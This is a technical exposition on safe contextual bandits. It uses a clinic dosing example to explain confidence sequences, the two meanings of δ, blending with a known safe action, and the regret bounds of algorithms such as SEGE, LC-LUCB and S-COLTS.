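A bandit runs many tests, and the chance of at least one error grows with each. If it runs 20 independent tests on borderline actions, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false acceptance is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which works whether or not the tests are independent. Each test is then allowed a 0.25% error rate, the threshold rises from 0.165 to 0.281, and an action with a gap of 0.3 passes 58% of the time instead of 91%. But the clinic cannot list its tests in advance when each patient may have a new combination of age, weight and kidney function.

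The clinic also retests the same dose as data arrive, and the dose needs to pass only once to reach a patient. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, by Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, describes an experimenter who collects more data to settle a promising but inconclusive result. An ordinary confidence interval is then no longer valid, because the sample size depends on the data. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues simulated the problem in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) with a fair coin worth +1 or −1, recomputing 95% intervals for the mean over as many as 100,000 tosses. Each interval misses the true mean about 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one has missed keeps growing. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that this chance reaches 1 with indefinite monitoring, so a clinic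 that retests a borderline dose forever at a 5% threshold will eventually pass it.

Selection raises the error rate further, because the system favours actions with high estimates. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the textbook case of $K$ standard normal variables. Each has mean zero, but the largest averages roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ when $K$ is large. For $K = 20$ the exact average is 1.87. If 20 borderline actions each have a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimated gap among them averages 0.187, which is above the 5% threshold. A system that always tries the best-looking action will play an unsafe one in 64% of such cases.

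Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. In another example from Shin and colleagues, an experimenter samples a yes-or-no outcome until the first success. If the true success rate is 0.5, the estimate at that point averages 0.69. They also cite an older theorem that applies more directly to the safety test. If sampling stops when an average crosses a preset upper boundary, that average is too high in expectation. So a dose's estimated gap tends to be too high when the dose first passes.

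The system's past choices also bias its estimates, this time downward. Suppose a dose scores 1 above or 1 below its true mean with equal chance, and the clinic tries it a second time only if the first result was good. Half the time, the clinic records a single bad result and stops, with an error of −1. Otherwise, the second result leaves an average error of 1 or 0, each with overall probability 1/4. The expected error is $-1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = -1/4$. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that many standard bandit algorithms produce this negative bias. They keep playing actions whose estimates are too high, which corrects those estimates, but stop playing actions whose estimates are too low, so those errors remain.

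Shin and colleagues warn against relying on estimates to be too low, which in a safety test would lead to the seemingly harmless error of false rejection. The negative bias holds for an action and a time fixed in advance, but the upward biases from using the data to decide when to stop and which action to choose can outweigh it. They prove that this happens in one algorithm for finding the best action.

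The formula with $\Phi$ may not hold even for a test of one action at one preset time. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, simulated a bandit with two actions, both with a true mean of 0.3 and normal noise. The algorithm played the action that looked better most of the time and explored at random otherwise. Across 5,000 repetitions of 1,000 rounds each, the standardised error of the final least squares estimate was far from normal. Because the two actions are equally good, early luck decides which one the algorithm favours, and the amount of data on each varies widely between repetitions. Khamaru and colleagues add a correction that makes the estimate's error approximately normal again in large samples, but this fixes only the single test and does not address the problem of many tests.

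### One event for the whole run

The repair is to stop counting errors test by test and define one event that covers them all. Let $\hat g_t$ and $e_t$ be the estimated gap and the error bar that the clinic uses in round $t$. The confidence event is

$$\mathcal E = \Big\{\, \lvert \hat g_t(x,a) - g(x,a) \rvert \le e_t(x,a) \ \text{ for every round } t, \text{ context } x \text{ and action } a \,\Big\}.$$

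This requirement covers infinitely many conditions, all of which hold in the linear model if the true weights lie in every round's confidence set. The 2011 choice of β ensures this with probability at least $1-\delta$. β therefore has to grow with the number of features but not with the number of contexts.

Two guarantees follow when the event holds.

**Every action that passes is safe on the event.** An action passes only if $\hat g_t \ge e_t$. On the event, the true gap $g$ is at least $\hat g_t - e_t$, so $g \ge 0$ for any action that passes.

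**An action passes if its gap is at least twice its error bar.** On the event, the estimated gap $\hat g_t$ is at least $g - e_t$. If $g \ge 2e_t$, then $\hat g_t \ge 2e_t - e_t = e_t$, and the action passes.

The proofs do not depend on how the system chose the action, when it ran the test or how many other tests it ran. The inequality holds for all actions in all rounds at once, so it holds for the action with the highest estimate and in the round when a dose first passes. Howard and colleagues show that intervals cover the truth in all rounds simultaneously with probability $1-\alpha$ if and only if they cover it with that probability at any round that a data-dependent rule might pick. On the event, none of the 20 borderline actions passes in any round, so testing them no longer creates 20 separate chances of error.

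Actions with gaps between zero and twice the error bar may pass or fail by chance. The factor of two is the best possible here, because an action with a smaller gap fails when its estimate is too low by the full error bar. The single test had the same factor, where each type of error had a 5% rate when the threshold was half the gap.

For the clinic, the second guarantee is weak at first. The error bar for the high dose in the patient with healthy kidneys was 0.283, so only a dose with a gap of at least 0.566 would have been certain to pass. No dose can have a gap above 0.5, because the highest possible score is 1 and the required level is 0.5. The high dose has a true gap of 0.1 and passed only because the estimate was 0.2 too high. The event held, so passing it was still correct. If the estimate were exactly right, the dose would pass once the clinic had data equivalent to about 450 patients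 on that case. To be certain of passing even with the least favorable data the event allows, it would need about 1,900. The single test needed only 68, but it allowed a 5% chance of each error.

### Why the bound survives adaptive choices

The confidence event is useful only if its probability is at least $1-\delta$ even when the clinic uses earlier scores to pick each dose. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proves this bound without using the normal distribution. The proof is easiest to follow as an argument about betting.

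Let $\eta_i = y_i - \theta^{*\top} z_i$ be the noise in patient $i$'s score, and let $W_t = \sum_{i=1}^t \eta_i z_i$. Substituting these into the least squares solution gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = V^{-1}(W_t - \lambda\theta^*).$$

The noise and the penalty each contribute to the error. In the norm that defines the confidence set, the penalty contributes at most $\sqrt\lambda\,S$, the second term of β. The noise contributes $\sqrt{W_t^\top V^{-1} W_t}$, which is called self-normalised because the matrix $V$ that sets its scale comes from the same random sequence of choices as $W_t$.

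Take any fixed list of $d$ numbers $\nu$ and define

$$M_t(\nu) = \exp\!\left( \frac{\nu^\top W_t}{R} - \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^t (\nu^\top z_i)^2 \right).$$

This is like a gambler's wealth that starts at 1. Each patient multiplies it by a factor that depends on the features $z_i$ and the noise $\eta_i$. The clinic settles the features before it sees the noise, and the assumption about $R$ implies that, given everything up to that point, the factor has an expected value of at most 1. The clinic's choice of doses can change the size and direction of the next bet, but it can't make the bet favourable. The expected wealth therefore stays at or below 1, however the clinic uses the earlier scores. A process like this is called a supermartingale.

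One choice of $\nu$ detects errors in only one direction, and the clinic cannot know in advance where its estimate will go wrong. The proof therefore spreads the starting money over all directions, averaging $M_t(\nu)$ over a normal distribution for $\nu$ with mean zero and covariance $I/\lambda$. The average is again a game that never favours the gambler, and the integral works out to

$$\bar M_t = \sqrt{\frac{\det \lambda I}{\det V}}\; \exp\!\left( \frac{W_t^\top V^{-1} W_t}{2R^2} \right).$$

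A large estimation error now means that the gambler's wealth is large. Since expected wealth is at most 1, Markov's inequality shows that wealth exceeds $1/\delta$ at any preset round with probability at most $\delta$. To cover all rounds, suppose the gambler stops the first time wealth exceeds $1/\delta$. Expected wealth is still at most 1 under this stopping rule, so the probability that wealth ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is also at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\bar M_t \le 1/\delta$ for every $t$ at once, and rearranging this inequality shows that the noise part of the error is at most the first term of β in every round.

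The stopping step is easy to overlook. A lemma in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses the same wealth process and the same averaging but states its bound for one preset round. Adaptive choices don't break that bound, but it does not cover a run. (The wealth process is a relative of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as data arrive.)

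The argument holds if the linear model is correct and the noise has mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than $R$ allows, regardless of how contexts arrive or how the system picks actions.

### What covering every round costs

The table shows the thresholds required for different 5% guarantees, for one action with 100 results and noise of 1. The last column gives the chance that an action with a gap of 0.3 passes if the clinic tests it only once, after those 100 results.

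| What the 5% covers | Threshold | Gap of 0.3 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test planned in advance | 0.165 | 91% |
| 20 tests, with the 5% split equally | 0.281 | 58% |
| Every round, by the betting argument with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.327 | 39% |
| 1,000 rounds, with the 5% split equally | 0.460 | 5% |

The last two thresholds also guard against underestimates, which accounts for a small part of the increase. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that splitting the 5% over rounds gives a threshold that rises with the length of the run, even for an action the system is not playing, while the betting bound depends only on how many times the system has played that action.

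The betting argument thus roughly doubles the threshold of the planned test. Howard and colleagues report a similar increase in width for their best intervals for a mean, which are at most twice as wide as ordinary ones over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

The clinic's error bar of 0.283 is the sum of two nearly equal parts, one for the penalty and one for noise. The noise part, 0.14, is about four standard errors, whereas a single test at the same 2% level would use 2.05. Covering every round, patient and dose therefore about doubles the allowance for noise, and adding the allowance for the penalty doubles the total again. The rest of the difference from the statistician's 0.06 comes from using an error rate of 2% instead of 5%.

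Richer models can require a much larger multiplier on the error bar. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) studied kernel models, which replace the short list of features with a flexible family of curves. Under suitable conditions on the kernel, the multiplier grows only logarithmically with the number of observations if the observation points do not depend on the noise, but the known multiplier can grow like a power of that number if the learner picks each point using earlier results.

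Researchers had asked since 2021 whether this extra width was unavoidable or only a weakness of the proofs. Hu and Simchi-Levi showed that it is unavoidable in the worst case by constructing a kernel and a rule for choosing points under which the error at one point, fixed in advance, reaches the order of the wider bound with probability at least 6/11. The question is still open for the two most common families of kernels, Matérn and squared exponential.

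### Two meanings of δ

Papers on safe bandits use δ in two different guarantees:

$$\text{whole run:}\quad P\big(g(x_t,a_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

$$\text{per round:}\quad P\big(g(x_t,a_t) \ge 0\big) \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ for each } t.$$

The per-round and whole-run guarantees differ only in whether "for every $t$" stands outside or inside the probability. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) calls this the key difference between a series of ordinary intervals and a confidence sequence. Amani and colleagues use the whole-run meaning, as do Pacchiano and colleagues. The multiplier in front of $\delta$ can vary, though. In the main theorem of Zhang and colleagues, every action is safe with probability at least $1-3\delta$.

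Khezeli and Bitar use the per-round meaning, calling an action $(\delta, b)$-safe at stage $t$ if its expected reward is at least $b$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability is over everything that could have happened by then, including the noise in earlier results and the policy's own random choices, so the action itself is random. This δ therefore already accounts for the policy's tendency to pick actions that look good, unlike the error rate of the single test, which applies to one action fixed in advance.

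With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 patients, the whole-run guarantee means that at least 95% of clinics following the procedure would never give an unsafe dose. Under the per-round guarantee, every clinic might give one, and each could expect as many as 50. The whole-run guarantee also allows an average of up to 50 unsafe doses per clinic, but only if at most 5% of clinics account for all of them. The whole-run guarantee is stronger because a run without violations has none in any given round.

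The clinic can extend the per-round guarantee to the whole run by giving each round its own risk level $\delta_t$ and making the levels add up to δ. Khezeli and Bitar do this in their simulation with $\delta_t = 6\bar\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$, which sums to $\bar\delta$ over infinitely many rounds. With $\bar\delta = 0.1$, the first round gets a risk of 6% and the hundredth 0.0006%. Because β depends on the logarithm of $1/\delta_t$, it grows slowly as $\delta_t$ shrinks. If the clinic divided its 2% in this way, β in round 100 would be 2.48 instead of 1.99. Khezeli and Bitar prove that the risk levels can shrink even faster, in proportion to $e^{-K\sqrt t}$ for a constant $K$, without changing the rate at which their regret bound grows.

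Their algorithm does not need this division, though. It takes its confidence sets from the 2011 theorem, which covers all rounds with a single δ. If it used the same δ in every round, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every action it passed during the whole run would be safe. Dividing the risk makes sense for a policy known only to be safe round by round, but here it duplicates protection the theorem already provides and makes the system very cautious. The division allowed for an unsafe action in up to 10% of their 250 simulated runs, or about 25, but no run had one.

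### What δ does not cover

Under either meaning of δ, individual patients can still do badly, because the gap is defined by expected scores. If scores on the high dose are roughly normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.25, about 34% of patients would score below 0.5, even though the dose is safe.

The chance that an action which has passed is unsafe depends on the mix of actions being tested, so δ alone does not give it. Suppose the single test, with its 5% and 91% pass rates, screens 900 borderline actions and 100 safe ones with a gap of 0.3. About 45 of the borderline actions and 91 of the safe ones pass, so a third of the actions that pass are unsafe. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates are safe, more than four in five of the actions that pass the same test are unsafe.

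The per-round guarantee has this gap too. Suppose a clinic gives the standard dose to a randomly chosen 95% of its patients and unsafe new doses to the other 5%. The clinic meets the guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$, even though every new dose that passed its safety test is unsafe.

The whole-run guarantee is better on average. The share of passed actions that are unsafe is zero whenever the confidence event holds, so its average over all runs is at most δ, counting runs in which nothing passes as zero. But if none of the new doses is safe, one can pass only when the event fails, and every new dose that passes is unsafe. A clinic that sees a new dose pass cannot tell from δ alone whether the event held.

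*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) limits the share of errors within a run with a criterion called *(α, δ)-safety*, where α is the fraction of cases that a learner may misclassify and δ is the chance that it exceeds that fraction. The learner tries to meet this criterion with as few tests as possible. Each test reveals the right answer for a case, whereas a clinic has no such test for a dose it has not yet given.

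## Starting from a known safe action, and what rejections cost in reward

With no data, the clinic's estimated weights are all zero, so every estimated gap is −0.5 and the safety test rejects even the standard dose. The clinic must therefore know from another source that at least one dose is safe.

In some problems, a bound on the weights is enough to find safe actions to start with. Amani and colleagues put a positive ceiling $c$ on a cost that has no fixed part, so an action whose features are all close to zero has a cost close to zero. If the weight vector has length at most $S$, every action $x$ with $\lVert Bx \rVert \le c/S$ is safe. This does not work for the clinic, because its bound allows all the weights to be zero, in which case every dose would score 0, below the required 0.5. The clinic has to rely on the doctors' experience with the standard dose, whose expected score of 0.7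 gives it a slack of 0.2.

Khezeli and Bitar point out that a learner can explore around the baseline only if there is some slack, meaning that the required level lies strictly below the baseline's expected reward. With zero slack, a clinic would have to give every patient an expected result at least as good as current practice. Even if it knew a safe dose, it could not try a new treatment unless it already knew that the treatment was no worse.

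### Mixing a new dose with the standard one

Write $\Gamma$ for the slack. Suppose the candidate action's estimated gap minus its error bar is $-m$, with $m > 0$, so the candidate fails the test. The clinic can still try a dose between the candidate and the standard one. If the candidate has features $z$ and the standard dose $z_0$, a blend with weight $w$ on the candidate has features

$$z_w = w z + (1-w) z_0.$$

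In the linear model, the gap of the blend is the same weighted average of the two gaps. On the confidence event the candidate's gap is at least $-m$, so the blend's gap is at least

$$-wm + (1-w)\Gamma.$$

This is zero or more whenever

$$w \le \frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma + m}.$$

The high dose failed the safety test for the patient with impaired kidneys, with $m = 0.147$. With a slack of 0.2, the largest permitted weight is $0.2/0.347 = 0.58$. The clinic can therefore raise this patient's exposure 58% of the way from 0.25 (the standard dose) to 1 (the high dose), which gives an exposure of 0.68 and a true expected score of 0.53. This blend is safe, even though the full high dose, with an expected score of 0.4, is not. The highest truly safe exposure is 0.75, so the clinic achieves most of the safe increase.

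This calculation uses the known score of the standard dose. If the clinic ignored that score and applied the ordinary test to the blend, it would have to stop at an exposure of 0.56, because the estimate for the standard dose has its own error bar. Pacchiano and colleagues build the known score into the fit by subtracting the part of each observed score that the safe action's known score explains and estimating only the rest.

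The set of doses that pass the test starts at the standard dose and expands as data arrive. For the first patient, the clinic knows only that the weight vector has length at most 1, so one extra unit of exposure can lower the expected score by at most 1. Raising exposure from 0.25 to 1 could therefore lower the score by as much as 0.75, which would put the gap at −0.55. The permitted weight is then $0.2/0.75 = 0.27$, so the first patient's exposure can go up to 0.45. With the data from 99 patients in the running example, the limit rises to 0.68. With more results, $m$ approaches its true value of 0.1 and the limit approaches 0.75.

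A blended dose provides less information than the full dose. Since the clinic knows the standard dose scores 0.7, the difference between a patient's score and 0.7 is a noisy measurement of $w$ times the effect of switching to the full dose. Dividing by $w$ estimates the full effect but multiplies the variance of the noise by $1/w^2$. At a weight of 0.27, one patient provides only about 7% as much information about the switch as a patient on the full dose. Halving the slack would halve this starting weight, and the clinic would need four times as many patients to learn the same amount.

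### Blending two actions and choosing between them at random

A blend is a single action, so every patient with impaired kidneys gets an exposure of 0.68 and has an expected score of 0.53. The clinic could instead choose at random, giving each such patient the full high dose with probability 0.58 and the standard dose otherwise. The average expected score would still be 0.53, but 58% of these patients would get a dose whose expected score is 0.4, so the constraint would hold only in expectation over the random choice.

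Pacchiano and colleagues study both versions. They argue that limiting every action played often makes a learner too cautious, and they offer the limit in expectation as a looser alternative for applications that can accept it. For problems with a short list of separate actions, their algorithm OPB chooses the probabilities by solving a small linear program, which always has a solution that uses at most two actions. When the solution needs two, one action's highest plausible cost is under the ceiling and the other's is over it. The probability of the riskier action is then $\Gamma/(\Gamma+m)$, with $\Gamma$ and $m$ measured from the highest plausible costs. This is the same formula as for blending, but here $w$ is the share of patients who receive the riskier treatment.

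That share can be large even for a treatment about which nothing is known. Suppose the clinic considers a new drug whose expected score could be as low as 0. Its worst possible gap is −0.5, so the permitted probability is $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$. The constraint in expectation would let the clinic give the untested drug to 29% of its patients from the first day, because the average expected score would be exactly 0.5 even in the worst case.

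### Safe actions that never pass

The advantage of randomising is that it works for actions the learner cannot blend. There may be no treatment halfway between two drugs, or the halfway treatment may not have the average of their effects. Suppose the new drug has its own feature, equal to 1 for patients who take it and 0 for everyone else. Results on the old drug then provide no information about the new drug's weight. Until a patient takes the new drug, the estimate of that weight stays at zero and its error bar doesn't shrink, so the drug keeps failing the test even if it is safe.

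Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can solve the strict version of the problem for an ordinary multi-armed bandit, where the results of one action provide no evidence about another.

An action can be isolated even when it shares features with the safe one. If the clinic could give only the standard dose or the high dose, with nothing in between, all its results would come from the standard dose. Those results are not enough to estimate the two weights separately, so the high dose would keep failing the test as long as showing it was safe required separate estimates.

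To rule out isolated actions, Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the set of available actions is star-convex around the known safe action, which means that every blend of an available action with the safe action is also available. Gangrade and Saligrama give a medical example with several treatments, each available at any dose from zero upwards. Giving no treatment is the safe action at the centre, and each treatment is a line leading out from it. The learner can raise the dose of each treatment separately without ever combining two drugs. The example requires the effect to be linear in the dose, and Gangrade and Saligrama acknowledge that a model with a curved response would usually be more appropriate.

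### SEGE: play the best guess when it passes

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm is called Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE). The floor $b$ applies to the reward itself, and the operator knows a baseline action whose expected reward is at least $b_0$, with $b_0 > b$. In each round, SEGE does the following:

1. It fits the weights and finds the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated reward.
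2. It plays the greedy action if that action's lower bound is at least $b$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $V$ is at least $c\sqrt t$, where $c$ is a constant that the operator sets.
3. Otherwise it explores, playing a blend with weight $\rho$ on a random action and $1-\rho$ on a safe one. The safe one is the action with the highest lower bound if that bound reaches $b_0$, and the baseline if it does not.

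The exploration weight $\rho$ comes from applying the mixing rule to the worst case. It is at most the slack $b_0 - b$ divided by the largest difference in expected reward that any two actions can have under the bound on the weights. The blend is therefore safe whichever random action SEGE draws.

The eigenvalue condition forces exploration even when the greedy action is safe. Without it, the learner could keep repeating one safe action and never learn that another is better. The threshold of $c\sqrt t$ balances the reward lost in exploration rounds against the reward lost in greedy rounds. SEGE needs only about $\sqrt T$ exploration rounds to meet it, and each loses at most a fixed amount. In the greedy rounds, the squared error of the estimated weights is at most of order $\log t/\sqrt t$. The available actions form a filled ellipse (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and the reward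 is nearly flat along the edge around the best action, so the greedy action's loss is proportional to the squared error. Adding the losses from both kinds of round gives an expected regret of at most $C\sqrt T\log T$, for a constant $C$ that depends on the problem.

Khezeli and Bitar simulated SEGE 250 times on a problem with two features, where the available actions fill a disk of radius 1. SEGE played no unsafe action in any run. The expected reward is 2.24 for the baseline and 2.40 for the best action, and the floor is 80% of the baseline, or 1.79. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and $\rho$ is 0.224. They also ran the main algorithm from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, which constrains only the running total of reward. That algorithm fell below the per-round floor early on, as its guarantee allows, but SEGE lost reward faster at first.

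In this set-up, SEGE starts slowly because the blends it plays while exploring around the baseline have an average expected reward of about 2.05, which is 0.35 below the best action. Playing the baseline every time would lose only 0.16 per round, so SEGE needs a long run to make up the difference. The set of actions that pass the test was still growing between round 10,000 and round 50,000.

### The optimistic-pessimistic method: strict about cost, generous about reward

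Pacchiano and colleagues use the error bars in both directions in their algorithm LC-LUCB, which keeps the expected cost at or below a ceiling. In each round, the algorithm:

1. computes the highest plausible cost of every available action and keeps those at or below the ceiling, which is the safety test;
2. adds $\alpha_r$ times the error bar to the estimated reward of each action that passes;
3. plays the action with the highest sum.

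An ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm has $\alpha_r = 1$. That is enough without a safety constraint, because the best action is always available and its upper confidence bound is at least its true reward. The action the algorithm plays has a bound at least as high, so the regret in that round can't exceed the amount by which this bound overstates the played action's true reward. With a safety test, this argument can fail because the test may reject the best safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues repair the argument with the mixing rule.

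Suppose the best safe action has an error bar of $e$ for both reward and cost, and earns $\Delta$ more than the known safe action. Its true gap is at least zero, so on the confidence event its lower bound is no worse than $-2e$. A blend with weight $w = \Gamma/(\Gamma+2e)$ on it therefore passes. The blend earns $(1-w)\Delta$ less than the best safe action, and the bonus has to make up for this. The blend's error bar is at least $we$, and one error bar's worth of the bonus may go to correcting an estimate that is too low. The condition is

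$$(\alpha_r - 1)\,we \ge (1-w)\Delta.$$

Since $(1-w)/w = 2e/\Gamma$, the error bar cancels and leaves

$$\alpha_r \ge 1 + \frac{2\Delta}{\Gamma}.$$

So the same multiplier works however much data the learner has. The learner does not know $\Delta$, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the known safe action earns $r_0$, then $\Delta$ is at most $1-r_0$, which is the value LC-LUCB uses.

For the clinic, the standard dose has an expected relief of 0.5, so $\alpha_r = 1 + 2 \times 0.5/0.2 = 6$. With a slack of 0.05 instead of 0.2, $\alpha_r$ would be 21. The safety constraint reduces reward through this larger bonus, which keeps the learner trying uncertain actions long after an unconstrained learner would have dropped them, because trying them may eventually let the best safe action pass the safety test.

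Each time the learner plays an action, the error bar for that action shrinks, and the sum of the error bars over a run grows only with the square root of its length. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$R(T) \le \left(1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\Gamma}\right)\beta\,\sqrt{2Td\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

If the operator does not know the safe action's reward and cost, the algorithm first plays that action repeatedly to estimate them. The number of rounds this takes depends on the slack, and the added regret is of order $(1-r_0)/\Gamma^2$ when the slack is small.

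Choosing the action with the highest sum can be a hard optimisation problem, even for a convex set of actions. It is easy when the actions lie on a finite number of lines leading out from the safe action. The highest sum on the part of a line that passes the test is always at one of its two ends, so the algorithm finds the farthest point that passes and compares its sum with the safe action's.

Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS, an earlier algorithm that ranks actions by a random draw of the weights. One test used ten features and ten lines of actions starting from a zero-cost action, so the slack equalled the ceiling. They tested ceilings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, averaging ten runs for each. LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS at every ceiling, and its costs stayed within the limit. They found the same with three and five features. At the ceiling of 0.8, the constraint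 had little effect on the final choice because the most rewarding action costs less than 0.561.

### S-COLTS: perturb the estimates, then scale back

Gangrade and Saligrama's S-COLTS (2025) replaces the large bonus with random noise, an approach known as Thompson sampling. It does not need to know the slack. It starts by playing the known safe action until the results determine the slack to within a factor of two, which takes on the order of $1/\Gamma^2$ rounds. After that, a typical round has four steps:

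1. Draw one random vector and scale it to the current uncertainty, so that it is larger in directions with less data.
2. Add the scaled vector to the estimated reward weights and subtract it from the estimated cost weights.
3. Find the action that would be best if these altered weights were exactly right. This preliminary action may be unsafe.
4. Move from the preliminary action towards the known safe action until the blend passes the ordinary safety test, and play that blend.

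If the data on the known safe action become too imprecise relative to the slack, S-COLTS goes back to playing that action for a while.

The last step applies the mixing rule again. When the safe action is zero in every feature, the weight on the preliminary action is at least $\Gamma/(\Gamma+M)$, where $M$ bounds how far the altered estimates can be from the truth. This step uses no random numbers, so the guarantee of zero violations holds whatever noise the operator chooses. Gangrade and Saligrama recommend less noise in practice than their regret proof requires, because less noise usually gives lower regret.

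S-COLTS makes progress when the noise makes the best safe action look both safe and at least as rewarding as it really is. Using one random vector for the reward and all the limits makes this more likely, since a draw that raises the action's apparent reward also makes it look safer on every limit. Zhang and colleagues, who use normally distributed noise in the same way, show that the chance is at least 16% per draw, regardless of the number of limits. If each limit had separate noise, every additional limit would add another chance of excluding the best safe action.

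The main advantage of S-COLTS is speed. The constraints in its third step are linear, whereas earlier strict methods put the error bars into the constraints, which makes them curved. Gangrade and Saligrama say that curved constraints can easily make the optimisation ten times slower. However, the regret bound of S-COLTS is about $\sqrt d$ times that of LC-LUCB, or about 3.2 times for ten features. Gangrade and Saligrama note that all known efficient algorithms for linear bandits have this extra factor, with or without safety constraints.

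Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm is a quantum version of S-COLTS that replaces ordinary averages with quantum estimates of the mean. Its regret grows with a power of $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$, but the slack still multiplies it in the same way. The learner also needs reversible access to a quantum simulation of the process that produces the results, which a clinic does not have.

### Regret grows as the slack shrinks

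The table gives the regret bounds for strict enforcement, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. $\Delta$ is how much more reward the best safe action gives than the known safe one.

| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SEGE | $\sqrt T$, times a constant that depends on the problem | The floor applies to the reward itself |
| LC-LUCB | $\left(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\Gamma}\right) d\sqrt T$ | All blends with the safe action are available |
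| S-COLTS | $\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Gamma}\right)\sqrt{d^3T} + \frac{d^2\Delta}{\Gamma^2}$ | All blends with the safe action are available |

The important quantity in the bounds for LC-LUCB and S-COLTS is the ratio of the known safe action's shortfall in reward to its slack, meaning its distance from the safety limit. A small slack does little harm if the known safe action is already nearly as good as the best safe one, because the learner loses little reward while it waits. The harm is greatest when the known safe action is both close to the limit and low in reward.

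Some of this cost is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that obeys the constraint, there is a problem on which its regret is at least

$$\max\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{8e^2},\; \frac{1-r_0}{21\,\Gamma^2}\right),$$

provided the run is long enough (here $e$ is the number 2.718…). The first term applies to any linear bandit, safe or not, and the second is the price of safety. It grows with $1/\Gamma^2$ for the reason the blended doses showed: the permitted weight is proportional to the slack, and the information from each result to the square of the weight.

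With the clinic's figures and a slack of 0.2, the second term is only 0.6, so the bound is almost uninformative. With a slack of 0.01, the term is 238, in runs of at least about 217,000 patients. The constants are too small for the formula to give useful forecasts, but the rate of growth matters. If the slack is of order $1/\sqrt T$ and the known safe action earns at most half the maximum reward, the second term grows in proportion to $T$. In the worst case, a learner then does no better, up to a constant factor, than one that never experiments.

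The upper and lower bounds differ in how the slack affects lost reward over long runs, and nobody has shown which is closer to the truth. In the upper bounds, the slack multiplies $\sqrt T$, so the loss it causes would keep growing throughout the run. In the lower bound, the slack appears only in a separate term that does not depend on $T$, so it would cause a fixed loss. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the exponent of 2 in their lower bound is right. For the quantum setting, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\Delta \min(T, 1/\Gamma)$ that holds even if the learner knows the exact slack, so better measurement can reduce the fixed loss but not remove it.

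### When the best safe action lies on the edge

Regret depends on the gap of the best safe action as well as on the slack at the start. On the confidence event, an action is certain to pass the test if its true gap is at least twice its error bar. If the best safe action has a gap of $g^* > 0$, the learner can explore until its error bars are below $g^*/2$, after which the best safe action passes in every round.

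Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, does this with its initial phase of random safe actions. If the operator knows $g^*$, this phase only needs a length that is proportional to $1/g^{*2}$ and grows logarithmically with $T$. After this phase, the safety constraint adds nothing to the regret, and the total regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$, the same order as without the constraint.

If the best safe action lies exactly on the edge, with $g^* = 0$, no finite amount of data makes it certain to pass. After $T'$ rounds of exploration the error bars are of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$, and the learner may have to stay about that far inside the edge for the rest of the run. The total loss is then roughly

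$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}},$$

which is smallest when $T'$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. The regret bound has the same order, up to logarithms. For a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

In the clinic, the best safe dose is normally right at the safety limit. If relief rises with exposure while the safety score falls, that dose takes the patient to an exposure of 0.75, where the expected score is exactly 0.5. The best safe dose has a margin only when the most effective dose is also comfortably safe, or when the clinic has few doses to choose from and none falls exactly on the limit.

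The slower rate may partly reflect the method of proof. Amani and colleagues use only the accuracy Safe-LUCB has reached by the end of its exploration phase, because later actions depend on one another in ways that are hard to analyse. They leave open whether a better rate is possible. LC-LUCB has a bound of order $\sqrt T$ even when the best safe action is on the edge, but its learner observes the cost directly. In Amani and colleagues' problem, the learner has to infer the constrained quantity from the losses. Pacchiano and colleagues say that their faster rate carries over to that problem only in special cases.

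An operator rarely knows $g^*$ in advance, so Amani and colleagues propose a variant that computes a lower bound on $g^*$ during exploration and stops exploring once the phase is long enough for that bound. They give no separate regret analysis for it, but in their simulation with a positive $g^*$ it did better than cautiously assuming that $g^*$ is zero. In another simulation, regret grew much faster without the exploration phase.

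The term "safety gap" has two meanings in these papers. Pacchiano and colleagues use it for the slack, the gap of the known safe action. Amani and colleagues use it for $g^*$, the gap of the best safe action. For the clinic's patient with impaired kidneys, the slack is 0.2 and $g^*$ is 0. Both appear in the denominators of regret bounds, so confusing them can make a hard problem look easy.

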